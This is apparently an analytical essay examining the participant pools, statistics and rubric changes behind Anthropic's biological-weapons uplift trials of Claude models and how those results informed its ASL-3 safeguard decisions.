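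Sepal AI also listed "Uplift Trials & Human Baselining" among its sample projects, for which it offered full support for secure in-person evaluations. (Human baselining means measuring how well people do a task so that a model can be compared with them.) Anthropic may therefore have used the firm to run part of the trials as well as to find participants, and the participants may have worked at a supervised site. Both are inferences, because Anthropic didn't describe the setting or any role for the firm beyond supplying participants.

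In another of Sepal AI's sample projects, PhD biologists from leading American institutions wrote a test of models' reasoning in cell and molecular biology. The firm could evidently find highly trained biologists when a client wanted them, but it could just as well have supplied finance consultants who had not studied biology since school.

Mercor is a much larger recruiter. *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor on the purchase, describes it as an AI-driven recruiting platform that connects specialised professionals with companies, mainly to train models for leading AI laboratories. When Mercor bought a different company in 2026, another law firm, Fenwick, repeated Mercor's claim to have a network of more than five million experts. With that many members, "expert" presumably covers everyone from leading specialists to people with ordinary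 professional experience.

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for "specialized, domain-specific knowledge" grows as models become more capable. He was announcing new investment in the company about a year and a half after Anthropic published the Opus 4 results, so his description may fit Mercor in 2026 better than it fits the company when it supplied Anthropic's contractors. The purchase of Sepal AI also came after both rounds of trials, so the firms were still separate companies during them, probably with different members and selection methods.

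Most of the outside recruits probably had a university education, because the professions that Sepal AI listed usually require one and Mercor describes its members as specialised professionals. Some may have had doctorates. They were probably also more used to AI models than the average graduate, since both firms make their money by supplying people who train and test such models. That familiarity would have helped the assisted groups without directly affecting the control groups.

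Their knowledge of biology is much harder to guess. The Sepal AI recruits scored 24% without Claude, slightly less than Anthropic's own employees. If most of those employees had no biology training, the recruits probably had little specialist knowledge either. But Anthropic did not say which employees it chose, and the biologists on its staff would be natural candidates.

Anthropic did not report how a trained virologist, or a graduate with no biology, would score on the same rubric in the same time without Claude. Its uplift scores reflect how close a plan came, in Anthropic's phrase "biomolecularly speaking", to a working solution. This suggests that biology knowledge earns points, but it is unclear how many. Without a reference score, an average of about 25% could be what beginners manage with two days of internet searching, or a normal result for biologists facing an unfamiliar and very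 demanding task.

Either firm could probably have supplied ten PhD biologists or ten graduates who had never taken a university biology course. Anthropic's instructions to the recruiters would therefore be better evidence of who took part than any description of the firms' networks, but Anthropic did not include the instructions in either card or in the September article.

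## How participants' starting skill moves the uplift ratio

More skilled participants can raise or lower the uplift ratio. They raise the control group's average, which lowers the ratio, but they may also ask Claude better questions and catch more of its mistakes, which would raise it. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of either effect, but arithmetic on its rounded averages shows how large they could be. The figures below come from that arithmetic unless they are credited to Anthropic or another study.

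The uplift ratio falls when greater starting skill raises the control group's average score by a larger percentage than the assisted group's. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, the control group averaged 25% and the assisted group averaged 63%. To keep the ratio the same, the assisted group would have to gain about 2.5 points for every point the control group gained. For example, if more skilled participants averaged 35% without Claude, they would need to average about 88% with it.

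In the February trials, Anthropic's employees scored 12.5% higher than the Sepal AI recruits without Claude (27% against 24%) and 14% higher with it (57% against 50%). These differences nearly cancelled out in the uplift ratio, which was 2.11× for the employees and 2.08× for the recruits. With gaps this small, the similarity of the ratios may be a coincidence.

The ratio also depends on the kind of skill participants start with. Recruits who train AI models for a living would probably produce a higher ratio than other people with the same knowledge of biology, because practice with the models directly helps only the assisted group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. If so, a chemist might gain more from Claude than a beginner or a virologist would, and the ratio would not simply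 fall as expertise rises.

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of the size of these effects. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments and worked on difficult biology tasks, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, they averaged 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, a ratio of 5.4×. Experts without AI averaged 22.2% on the same questions. The study did not test experts with AI, but even a perfect score would have given them a ratio of only 4.5×.

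Zhang and colleagues also found that participants often did worse with the models than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the assisted novices averaged 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. Unskilled users can evidently leave much of a model's help unused, so people who are better at using AI could raise the assisted average.

### The ceiling on the ratio

If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible ratio is 100 divided by the control group's average:

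| Control group | Average | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal AI recruits, February | 24% | 4.17× |
| Anthropic employees, February | 27% | 3.70× |
| Sepal AI and Mercor contractors, May | 25% | 4.00× |

All three pools, not only the May contractors, could therefore not reach the 5× threshold, because a trial can reach it only if the control group averages 20% or less.

In May, Anthropic added an alternative test, raw uplift of at least 0.8. Ho and Berg considered two readings of this test, and both have the same limit as 5× uplift. If raw uplift is a plain difference in scores, a gain of 80 percentage points is possible only from a baseline score of 20% or below. Under the other formula, 0.8 is equivalent to 5×.

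Similarly, if the control group averages more than about 35.7%, even perfect assisted plans give a ratio below the 2.8× line. With sufficiently knowledgeable participants, every model would therefore fall below the line, however dangerous it was. The actual control averages were low enough to avoid this, but a group scoring only about 11 points higher would have exceeded the limit.

In the long-form virology task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, all participants received the key scientific paper. The control group averaged 58% and the group with AI models 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that providing the paper had left less room for the models to help. Models could also have less room to help participants who already know the important literature. However, the task had other problems, including a missing section of the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models.

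### What "total uplift" may have meant

Rubric scores could not show a 5× uplift, so Anthropic's threat analysis may not have been about them. Anthropic wrote that it estimates success rates across entire workflows for people with and without a model. Total uplift may originally have meant the ratio of those rates, since a low success rate could rise fivefold.

The ratio of average scores can be below 2.8× even when the ratio of success rates is far above it. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and an attacker's chance of getting each one right is 25% without Claude and 63% with it. The chance of getting all three right rises from about 1.6% to 25%, a sixteenfold increase, although the chance for each step rises only 2.5-fold. Real steps are not independent and a rubric score is not a probability, so this example does not measure the actual risk from Claude Opus 4.

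Researchers also use other multipliers under the name of uplift. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI models were 4.16× more accurate, but average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5×. The 4.16× appears to be an odds ratio, because the paper gives an odds-ratio confidence interval with it. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the Claude Opus 4 scores were treated as chances, the same formula would give:

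(63 ÷ 37) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) ≈ 5.1×

Anthropic did not indicate that it used odds, and the odds formula suits rubric scores poorly. But the same two averages give a ratio below 2.8× under one common definition and above 5× under another, so ranking Anthropic's 2.53× against the other study's 4.16× could mislead.

### How close Claude Opus 4 came to 2.8×

If the control group had averaged 22.5% or less and the assisted group had still scored 63%, Claude Opus 4 would have reached the 2.8× line, because 63% divided by 2.8 is 22.5%. The control group actually averaged 25%, only 2.5 points higher.

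The next table shows how the uplift ratio changes with the control group's starting skill. In the second column, the assisted average stays at 63%, as if Claude brought everyone up to the same level. In the third, Claude adds 38 points for everyone, as it did on average in the trial. The true pattern could differ from both.

| Control average | Ratio if the assisted average stays at 63% | Ratio if Claude always adds 38 points | Assisted average needed for 2.8× |
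|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.15× | 2.90× | 56% |
| 25% (the actual result) | 2.52× | 2.52× | 70% |
| 27% | 2.33× | 2.41× | 76% |
| 35% | 1.80× | 2.09× | 98% |

Anthropic reported 2.53× for the actual result, presumably because it divided the averages before rounding them.

Under both assumptions, Claude Opus 4's uplift ratio would have exceeded 2.8× with less knowledgeable participants and fallen further below it with more knowledgeable ones. This is the main reason it matters whether the contractors had studied biology. If CBRN-3 describes people who would have scored 20% on this rubric without help, the trial probably understated Claude's uplift for them.

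A lower score from one control participant could have raised the ratio to 2.8×. If someone in the nine-person control group who scored 40% had scored 17.5% instead, the group's average would have dropped to 22.5%. For the assisted group to raise the ratio to 2.8× with higher scores, its nine participants would have needed an extra 7 points on average, or 63 points in total.

A control participant who secretly used a chatbot would have lowered the uplift ratio by raising the control group's average. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people in a control group may use commercially available AI after hours, and that search engines increasingly include AI-generated answers. If one of nine control participants had scored 50% with such help, the other eight would have averaged about 21.9%, and the ratio without that participant would have been 2.88×. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Anthropic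 did not describe any checks against it. Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to use a search setting without AI summaries and tracked model use on their own platform, though they could not rule out use elsewhere.

### Comparing people from the same pool

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the uplift ratio is about 2.1× within each February pool, but 1.85× (50 ÷ 27) or 2.38× (57 ÷ 24) across the two pools. The within-pool ratios are better estimates of Claude's effect because the cross-pool ratios also include any difference between employees and outside recruits.

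A combined trial avoids this problem only if each group contains a similar mix of people. The following invented example shows how much the mix can matter when two recruiting firms supply people of very different ability:

| Firm | Average without the model | Average with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 45% | 3.0× |
| B | 35% | 70% | 2.0× |

With five people from each firm in both groups, the control group averages 25% and the assisted group 57.5%, a ratio of 2.3×. If the control group instead has seven people from firm A and three from firm B, and the assisted group has the reverse, the ratio rises to 2.98×. Swapping the two mixes gives 1.81×, even though the model is equally helpful in all three cases.

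Random assignment does not reliably prevent such imbalances in small groups. If an organiser randomly divided ten people from each firm into two groups of ten, a split of seven to three or worse would happen almost one time in five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends measuring people's expertise and AI literacy first. For studies with fewer than 500 participants, it recommends then randomising separately among people with similar backgrounds and reporting how well balanced the groups are. Anthropic did not say whether it took these steps in May.

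Even when a trial has equal numbers from each pool, people who already do well without the model count for more in the combined ratio, because a ratio of averages weights each pool by its control score. In the invented example, the combined ratio of 2.3× is therefore closer to firm B's 2.0× than to firm A's 3.0×. If firm A's recruits were the ones who resembled the threshold actor, the combined ratio would fall below 2.8× even though their own ratio was above it. Publishing separate results for each pool, as Anthropic did in February, lets readers check for this.

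### The precision of the May ratios

Even if the May participants were exactly the right kind of people, there were too few of them to measure the ratio precisely. The calculation again assumes nine people in each group and random assignment. If Anthropic's "±" is a standard deviation, the standard error of the control average is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control group's average. The same standard error is 7% of the Claude Opus 4 group's average. The relative error of the ratio combines the two:

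relative error ≈ √(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.187

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.187), or about 1.44, gives an approximate 95% range of 1.75× to 3.63×. If "±" is already the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, the calculation skips the division by √9 and the factor rises to about 1.75.

| Model | If "±" is a standard deviation | If "±" is a 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.75× to 3.63× | 1.44× to 4.41× |
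| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.15× to 2.46× | 0.94× to 3.0× |

These ranges are approximate, particularly with such small groups. If Anthropic calculated its half-widths with the larger multiplier for small samples, the underlying standard errors are smaller and the Claude Opus 4 range in the last column narrows to about 1.6× to 4.1×.

Both ranges for Claude Opus 4 include 2.8×, so its true ratio could be above or below that figure. If the trial were repeated with new people from the same sources, the ratio would exceed 2.8× about one time in three under the standard deviation reading, and somewhat more often under the other reading.

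The meaning of "±" matters more for Claude Sonnet 4. Under the standard deviation reading, the whole range is below 2.8×, so the trial supports the claim that the model's uplift was acceptable for these participants. Under the other reading, the range includes both no uplift and a ratio above 2.8×. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard, equivalent to a 99.5% range, for new claims about AI's effects. By that standard, even the standard deviation reading gives a range of about 0.97× to 2.9×. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by stating what "±" means.

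Most of the uncertainty in the uplift ratio comes from the control group, because its average is low and an error of a few points changes the ratio a lot. Under the standard deviation reading, the control group accounts for about 86% of the variance in the Claude Opus 4 estimate. Doubling the control group to 18 people would narrow the range to about 1.9× to 3.3×, while doubling the assisted group would barely change it.

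Zhang and colleagues described earlier uplift studies with 8 to 10 participants as extremely small. Distinguishing a true ratio of about 2.5× from 2.8× with 95% confidence would take more than 100 people in each group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) arrives at a similar size by a different argument. It proposes making the assisted group about as large as one divided by an attacker's chance of giving up after a failed attempt. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, enough for a reasonable chance of seeing a success that occurs only 1% of the time. A group of nine could easily include no such success.

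The comparison between the two Claude 4 models is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the control group's average. The Claude Opus 4 group scored 1.5× as much as the Claude Sonnet 4 group (63 ÷ 42). The ratio stays above 1× under both readings, with an approximate range of 1.2× to 1.9× under the standard deviation reading and 1.1× to 2.1× under the other. The comparison still assumes that the two assisted groups were equally skilled.

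### The 1.53× regrading

Anthropic reported in May that Deloitte's updated rubric put the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53×, compared with the earlier headline figure of about 2.1×. Against the updated figure, Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53× was 65% higher and Claude Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70× was 11% higher. Using the earlier figure understates the increase for Claude Opus 4 and misleadingly makes Claude Sonnet 4 look less helpful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

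The wording suggests that Deloitte regraded the February plans. If so, the change in rubric alone lowered the ratio by about a quarter, since the participants, model and plans stayed the same. Anthropic didn't publish the regraded averages or state whether the 1.53× ratio covers both February pools.

To lower the ratio, Deloitte's new rubric must have reduced the assisted plans' scores relative to the unassisted plans' scores. Tougher grading for everyone would not have done this, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, and subtracting the same number of points from every plan raises it. Deloitte may, for example, have given less credit for plausible detail that Claude could easily supply, or more credit for basic steps that people could find online.

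Anthropic kept the 2.8× threshold when the rubric changed, and did not explain why it still marked an acceptable level of risk. If the new rubric lowered the May ratios by the same proportion as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5× under the old rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.3×. The proportion may have been different, since the May participants may have written different kinds of plans. But the choice of rubric could plausibly have determined whether Claude Opus 4 was above or below 2.8×.

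*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers not to change their measures partway through a study or, if they must, to report both the original and revised analyses. Anthropic changed its rubric between rounds, when changes are more reasonable, and published both ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It mainly left out the averages behind the 1.53× figure.

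Using the 1.53× removes the rubric from the comparison between rounds, assuming that Deloitte used the same updated version for the May plans. Several other differences remain:

| Factor | February | May | Likely effect on the May ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Anthropic employees and Sepal AI recruits | Sepal AI and Mercor contractors | Could be higher or lower |
| Tools | Any software, but no mention of Claude's Research tools | Extended thinking and Research tools available | Higher |
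| Working time | 12 hours over two days | Up to two days, hours not stated | Unknown |
| Model | Variants of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 or an early Claude Sonnet 4 | Higher if the newer model was more capable |

The Research tools search the web and compile the results, so they could have saved the assisted participants a lot of work. Including them in the trial was reasonable because a real attacker might have them too, but they may account for some of the increase that a reader would otherwise credit to Claude Opus 4 itself. They do not explain the gap between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic described the same tools for both.

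The effect of the new participants is the hardest to estimate. Suppose Deloitte's regrading covered equal numbers from both February pools, whose original averages combine to 25.5% without Claude and 53.5% with it. A ratio of 1.53× could then mean that only the assisted average changed, dropping to about 39%, or that only the control average changed, rising to about 35%.

If the February and May control groups scored almost the same on the updated rubric, a change in starting skill probably explains little of the increase in the ratio. If the February participants instead scored 10 points higher without Claude than the May contractors, much of the increase from 1.53× to 2.53× could have come from recruiting people who knew less, because Claude Opus 4's 63% would have given a ratio of only 1.80× against a 35% control average. Anthropic could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing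 the regraded February control average.

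## Whether the participants stood for the actor

A participant stands for the CBRN-3 actor if that actor would have scored about as well as the participant on the same task, both with and without Claude. A shared degree or profession matters only as far as it affects those scores. Anthropic's employees and contractors could have differed from a real attacker in what they knew, how well they used Claude, how hard they tried and how long they had. Anthropic did not publish their backgrounds, so an outsider can only reason about whether each difference would have raised or lowered the measured uplift.

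### Education and knowledge of biology

The employees may have matched the threshold's level of formal education fairly well. Many people at an AI company have degrees in computer science, mathematics or physics, so they are STEM graduates without training in biology. They are probably more capable than the average graduate, though, because a leading AI company can hire selectively. People who often read unfamiliar research would find more on the internet, which would raise the control score and tend to lower the ratio. Using such capable participants is a flaw if CBRN-3 describes a typical graduate. But if it describes the most capable few among a very large number of graduates, a clever employee who knows no biology represents them better than a graduate picked at random.

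Some contractors could have had more expertise than CBRN-3 describes and others less, because Sepal AI advertised academic PhDs and finance consultants in the same network. Five PhD biologists and five finance consultants might average about the same score as ten engineering graduates, even though nobody in the mixed group would fit CBRN-3's description. The mixed group's uplift ratio would combine Claude's value to specialists with its value to people who know less science than the threshold assumes.

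Knowledge of biology probably affects the scores more than the level of a degree does, partly because it helps people catch Claude's mistakes. According to Anthropic, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience tested the Claude 4 models over three days and found that both still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success "for many actors". That wording allows for other actors who would notice the errors and correct them, as a microbiologist might. A software developer would more likely copy them into the plan. If the pools included trained biologists, the assisted scores overstate how well a beginner would do with Claude.

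In both rounds, every plan contained at least one critical failure. This result is reassuring if the participants were biologists, because people better prepared than the threshold actor still failed. It is less reassuring if they were complete beginners, because a slightly better-prepared attacker might have succeeded. A ratio below 2.8×, by contrast, is most convincing when the participants were beginners, because a model may have little room to help experts. To make both results as strong as possible, Anthropic would have needed a pool of beginners and a pool of biologists, scored separately.

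Members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which writes the company's reports on dangerous capabilities, would have been a poor choice of participants whatever they had studied. They might have known the threat analysis behind the trial or even parts of the rubric, and that knowledge, which no outside attacker has, would have helped them score well in either group. Anthropic did not say whether it excluded them.

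### Skill with AI, and the case for using employees

Employees almost certainly knew Claude better than most STEM graduates do. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said its engineers and researchers across the company already used its coding tool, Claude Code. Such practice tends to raise the ratio. Employees in the control group may also have been out of practice at researching a subject without an AI model, which would raise the ratio further.

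The first of these effects is arguably a good match for the threshold, because under the RSP Anthropic is supposed to plan for attackers who are skilled at using models. Other evaluations show how much a tester's skill can matter. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compared scores for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic's testers got 0.21, while METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had got 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In another case, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, and the model's success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. None of these tests involved people writing plans, but they suggest that unskilled users could badly underestimate a model.

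Employees also have practical advantages. Anthropic wants very few people to use an unguarded version of Claude, and its staff already work under contract on systems it controls. They can start as soon as a new snapshot is ready, while recruiting and vetting outsiders takes time. Speed was useful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic was testing six snapshots before a release. If the company mainly wanted an early estimate of the most uplift Claude could provide, its own staff were a sensible choice.

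However, employees have a stake in the result. Ho and Berg argued that AI companies have an incentive to test too little, or to underreport what they find, because evidence of biological risk brings extra safety work. An employee might likewise try less hard, knowing that a very good plan could delay a product that colleagues had spent months building. Another might care deeply about misuse and work unusually hard to show that the model was dangerous. Either could change the score without cheating. The employee who scored 91% evidently did not hold back, but that is little evidence of how hard the others tried.

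Outsiders also cannot repeat a trial on a company's own staff, and results from such a small and unusual workforce are hard to extend to graduates in general. Anthropic's February trial partly met these objections by including Sepal AI recruits for comparison. The two groups' ratios were almost the same, so employment at Anthropic did not visibly distort the result, but the scores varied too much to rule out a moderate effect. In May the company used only contractors, which removed the conflict of interest but also the comparison with people who knew its model well.

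### Motivation, time and teamwork

Anthropic cannot recruit people who want to make a weapon. It can only imitate an attacker's determination, for example by paying more for better plans. Employees may have cared about the outcome for its own sake, while contractors may have worked mainly for the fee.

Low effort probably lowers the control group's score more than the Claude group's. Searching the internet is slow, so a person who gives up early has little to hand in, whereas Claude can produce pages of detailed text in a few minutes. Unmotivated participants would therefore make Claude look more helpful than it would be to someone prepared to search for weeks. Ho and Berg thought laboratory studies might instead underestimate uplift, because participants lack a real attacker's motivation and "grit". Both could be true, because a persistent person in a laboratory can keep using a model's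 advice as experiments fail, while participants in a two-day writing task see no failures before their plans are graded.

The time limit raises a similar problem. Suppose a graduate could write a certain plan in 30 hours with the internet alone and in 10 hours with Claude. In a 12-hour trial, only the assisted participant would finish, but an attacker with a year could finish either way. To the extent that Claude saves time on work people could do anyway, a short trial exaggerates its importance. But a short trial could also miss help that matters only later, such as explaining an unexpected result or teaching a subject over several months. Ho and Berg gave overly short studies as another reason why measured uplift might be too low. For written plans alone, exaggeration seems the larger risk, because in two days Claude mostly offered faster access to written information.

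Teamwork probably affects the ratio in the same direction as time. A person working alone has no colleagues to fill gaps in knowledge or catch errors, and would depend more on Claude for both. If participants worked alone, as the cards suggest, the ratio is probably higher than it would have been for small teams. But a team might be better at dividing a long task between several conversations with the model, or at noticing when its answers disagree.

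### Materials and laboratories

Participants in a written trial don't have to obtain anything, so neither pool's access to materials could have affected the scores much, though a contractor with laboratory experience might have had a more realistic idea of what a person can buy or borrow. The larger mismatch is that a real actor has to obtain the equipment, and Claude can help write it into a plan but can't supply it. If materials are the main obstacle, uplift on a written plan overstates uplift in a real attempt, whoever the participants are.

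Ho and Berg presented this as one of two objections that existing evaluations do not fully address. They cited virologists who say that well-equipped laboratories are expensive to run and hard to acquire without attracting attention. They also gave the counterargument that many people already have access to such laboratories, and that an attacker might not need one. They suspected that the Claude 4 trial covered the question only marginally, through what participants wrote about gaining access. In its September 2025 article, Anthropic argued that cheaper and more standardised biotechnology is making materials less of an obstacle. That would narrow the gap between a written plan and a real attempt, but the company did not estimate by how much.

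The other objection concerns somatic tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by working with their hands. Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstate its importance, since expert virologists do not seem to treat it as much more serious than other barriers. Experienced laboratory workers would have an advantage in a real attempt that a written trial could not fully measure. Anthropic answers doubts about written trials by saying that its threshold is conservative, but this addresses the task rather than the participants. A conservative threshold compensates for a mismatch between the participants and the actor only if the mismatch is small enough, and readers cannot check that without knowing who took part.

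The participants' short deadline, modest motivation and solitary work probably made the measured ratio too high for the threshold actor, while their greater knowledge of biology could have made it too low. An outsider cannot combine these effects, so the published 2.53× for Claude Opus 4 could overestimate or underestimate the ratio for the people CBRN-3 describes.

### What outside readers said

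Outside readers commented more on Anthropic's thresholds and secrecy than on its participants. Ho and Berg examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies and found that most, apart from public question sets, were described in so little detail that readers must take the results on trust. They said the same of the companies that had disclosed the most. They would put more trust in tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart or RAND, a research organisation.

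Anthropic says it withholds some details because they are sensitive, and Ho and Berg partly accepted this. They agreed that a public rubric might help an attacker, but thought that safety was "unlikely to be the full story", because companies also leave out apparently harmless details such as the range of possible scores. The participants' degrees are a similar case. Anthropic evidently did not consider such information dangerous elsewhere in the card that reports the Opus 4 trial, where it published the kinds of degree held by the novices, intermediates and experts who had answered its 33 questions about biological weapons.

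Despite their doubts, Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision to activate ASL-3. They did not think the evaluations gave strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a weapon, but they thought this was plausible enough that Anthropic could not dismiss it. Their argument mostly holds even if the participants were a poor match for the actor, because more doubt about the trial makes a high risk harder to rule out. For the same reason, a poor match would make the trial weaker evidence that a model is safe.

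Stein-Perlman focused on that second use. In June 2025 he called the thresholds of the uplift trial "absurd" and complained that Anthropic had not explained how it concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern. Anthropic's repeated statement that Sonnet 4 is less capable than Opus 4, he wrote, does not show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. His logic is sound, but Anthropic also reported an uplift ratio of 1.70× for Sonnet 4, and Deloitte's testers found that the model performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

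A mismatch in the participants would also have to be large to overturn the Sonnet 4 result on its own. With the assisted average fixed at 42%, the control group would have needed to average 15%, instead of 25%, for the ratio to reach 2.8×. For Opus 4, with its own assisted average fixed, a control average of 22.5% would have been enough. Uncertainty about who took part would therefore weaken a claim that Opus 4 was below 2.8×, which Anthropic did not make, much more than it weakens Anthropic's actual claim about Sonnet 4.

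The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025), was more favourable, and thought Anthropic was taking its evaluations more seriously than other companies were. He quoted the scores of both February pools without objecting that one consisted of Anthropic's own staff. He worried that participants had less scaffolding than ordinary users would soon have, so the trial would understate the help an attacker could get a few months later. He also noted that a ratio of about 2.1× was below Anthropic's threshold, "but not by all that much".

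Anthropic had already written in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards. The extra tools in the May trial at least partly addressed the concern about scaffolding, though Anthropic did not present the change as a response to anyone. The tools made the trial's conditions closer to an attacker's, but they did not show that the participants were closer to an attacker, since a person who rarely uses AI may ignore better tools.

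In its July 2025 indicator, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic just for running an uplift trial. A company would get the same "Yes" for a trial with virologists as for one with accountants. This gives companies a reason to run trials but little reason to describe the participants. Anthropic also opened itself to more detailed criticism by reporting trials of its newest models, which its competitors were not doing in mid-2025.

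### How other studies described their participants

In RAND's 2023 red-team study, teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and each participant worked for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. RAND described the participants' mix of experience in biology and with language models, and ran a few extra teams that lacked one or both. It found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. In September 2025, Anthropic described its own results as an important update to a 2023 experiment of similar design, and attributed the change to better models. But RAND's participants had more time and worked in teams, so the models may not be the only reason for the different result.

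In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The gains from GPT-4 were not statistically significant in either group. Even the students knew more biology than a typical computer scientist, but readers can allow for this mismatch because OpenAI stated its entry requirements.

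Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial in February 2026 with 153 novices, some of whom had AI models while the others had only the internet. The groups did not differ significantly on the primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. The participants worked with real materials, so the trial tested part of what a written plan leaves out. A model can improve people's plans without making them noticeably better at laboratory work, so the trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's results.

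The 2024 laboratory pilot in which Anthropic saw no uplift among eight participants is harder to interpret. If four people had Claude and four did not, uplift on a pass-or-fail task would have been statistically significant by the usual standard only if all four with Claude passed and all four without it failed. Everyone did well, including the people with only the internet, so the pilot could hardly have detected uplift even if Claude was useful. Ho and Berg warned that laboratory studies with very simple tasks might overstate uplift, but here the simple tasks seem to have hidden any that existed.

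Anthropic suggests that the pilot makes hands-on skill look like less of a barrier, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how much laboratory experience the eight participants had. Their success is a small but real piece of evidence if they had never worked in a laboratory, but if they had taken laboratory courses at university, it shows only that trained people can follow basic protocols. Anthropic's article does not describe their experience, though it calls the results surprising, which suggests that Anthropic expected them to struggle.

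The company then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, to find out whether AI can help non-experts do expert-level laboratory work. It expected the control group by itself to measure how far a lack of tacit knowledge limits people without AI. The control groups in the written trials could have provided a similar measure for theoretical knowledge if Anthropic had said what their members knew.

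### A checklist for a participant pool

*Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard summary to accompany AI evaluations, finds that most existing reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. The proposal concerns auditors, but the same facts matter at least as much for participants, because an uplift trial measures their performance.

The questions below apply this idea to the two rounds. Some answers are inferences from the cards.

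| Question | February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Did an entry rule keep out people trained in biology? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did Anthropic publish scores for known beginners and known experts on the same rubric? | No | No |
| Could participants get the most out of the model? | Employees probably could; less clear for Sepal AI recruits | Better tools, but participants' skill unknown |
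| Were participants free of a stake in the result? | Employees were not; recruits probably were | Probably |
| Did better plans earn a reward? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Were participants new to the task and the rubric? | Not stated; some employees might have known the rubric | Not stated; some contractors might have taken part in February |
| Did the time and teamwork resemble a real attempt? | No; 12 hours, apparently alone | No; two days at most, apparently alone |
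| Can readers see each pool's scores? | Yes | No |

The second question matters most, because a good answer to it could make up for a missing answer to the first. If Anthropic gave the May task to ten engineering graduates with no biology training and they averaged about 25% without Claude, the May control group would be a fair match for the threshold actor's starting skill, whatever degrees its members held. If the graduates averaged 10%, the contractors knew too much to stand in for that actor, and the published ratios would be weak evidence of how much Claude helps beginners.

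## What the trial results contributed to the ASL-3 decisions

The trials mattered most for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models that stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic needed evidence that each model was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, and the uplift ratio was one of the few numbers that supported this. Anthropic decided on ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 before finishing its tests, and other results gave stronger grounds for concern than the ratio did.

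### February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep a model under ASL-2 if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet met this condition and drew two arguments from the trial. The first was that the uplift ratio, about 2.1×, was below 2.8×. The second was that no participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures, so the total help the model could give was still limited.

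The rest of the February evidence was mixed. In a long virology task, the model had to complete 13 subtasks by itself, using software tools. A score below 50% would have counted towards ruling out ASL-3, and a score above 80% towards ruling it in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, so the result was inconclusive. It also beat human experts on a set of virology questions with images, and did so well on a public biology benchmark that Anthropic stopped using it to rule anything out. More reassuringly, the model scored well below the threshold on the 33 weapons questions, and Deloitte's specialists found that it still made errors that would have prevented real-world success.

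The trial was therefore a large part of the case for ASL-2, although its results were only partly reassuring. The assisted groups averaged 50% and 57%, well below the 80% that Anthropic had pre-registered as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. An average below 50% would have suggested that several key steps were wrong, but neither group scored that low.

Anthropic evidently found the decision difficult. Normally its Frontier Red Team writes a report and the Alignment Stress Testing team, also internal, criticises it. This time the teams went through several rounds of this, because the first results showed what the company called complex patterns.

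Anthropic also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, citing its recent weapons testing. It later explained that, after the launch, it decided to put its next most advanced model under the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to start improving them through use. The February trial thus helped keep Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2 and, by showing some uplift, probably helped move Claude Opus 4 to ASL-3.

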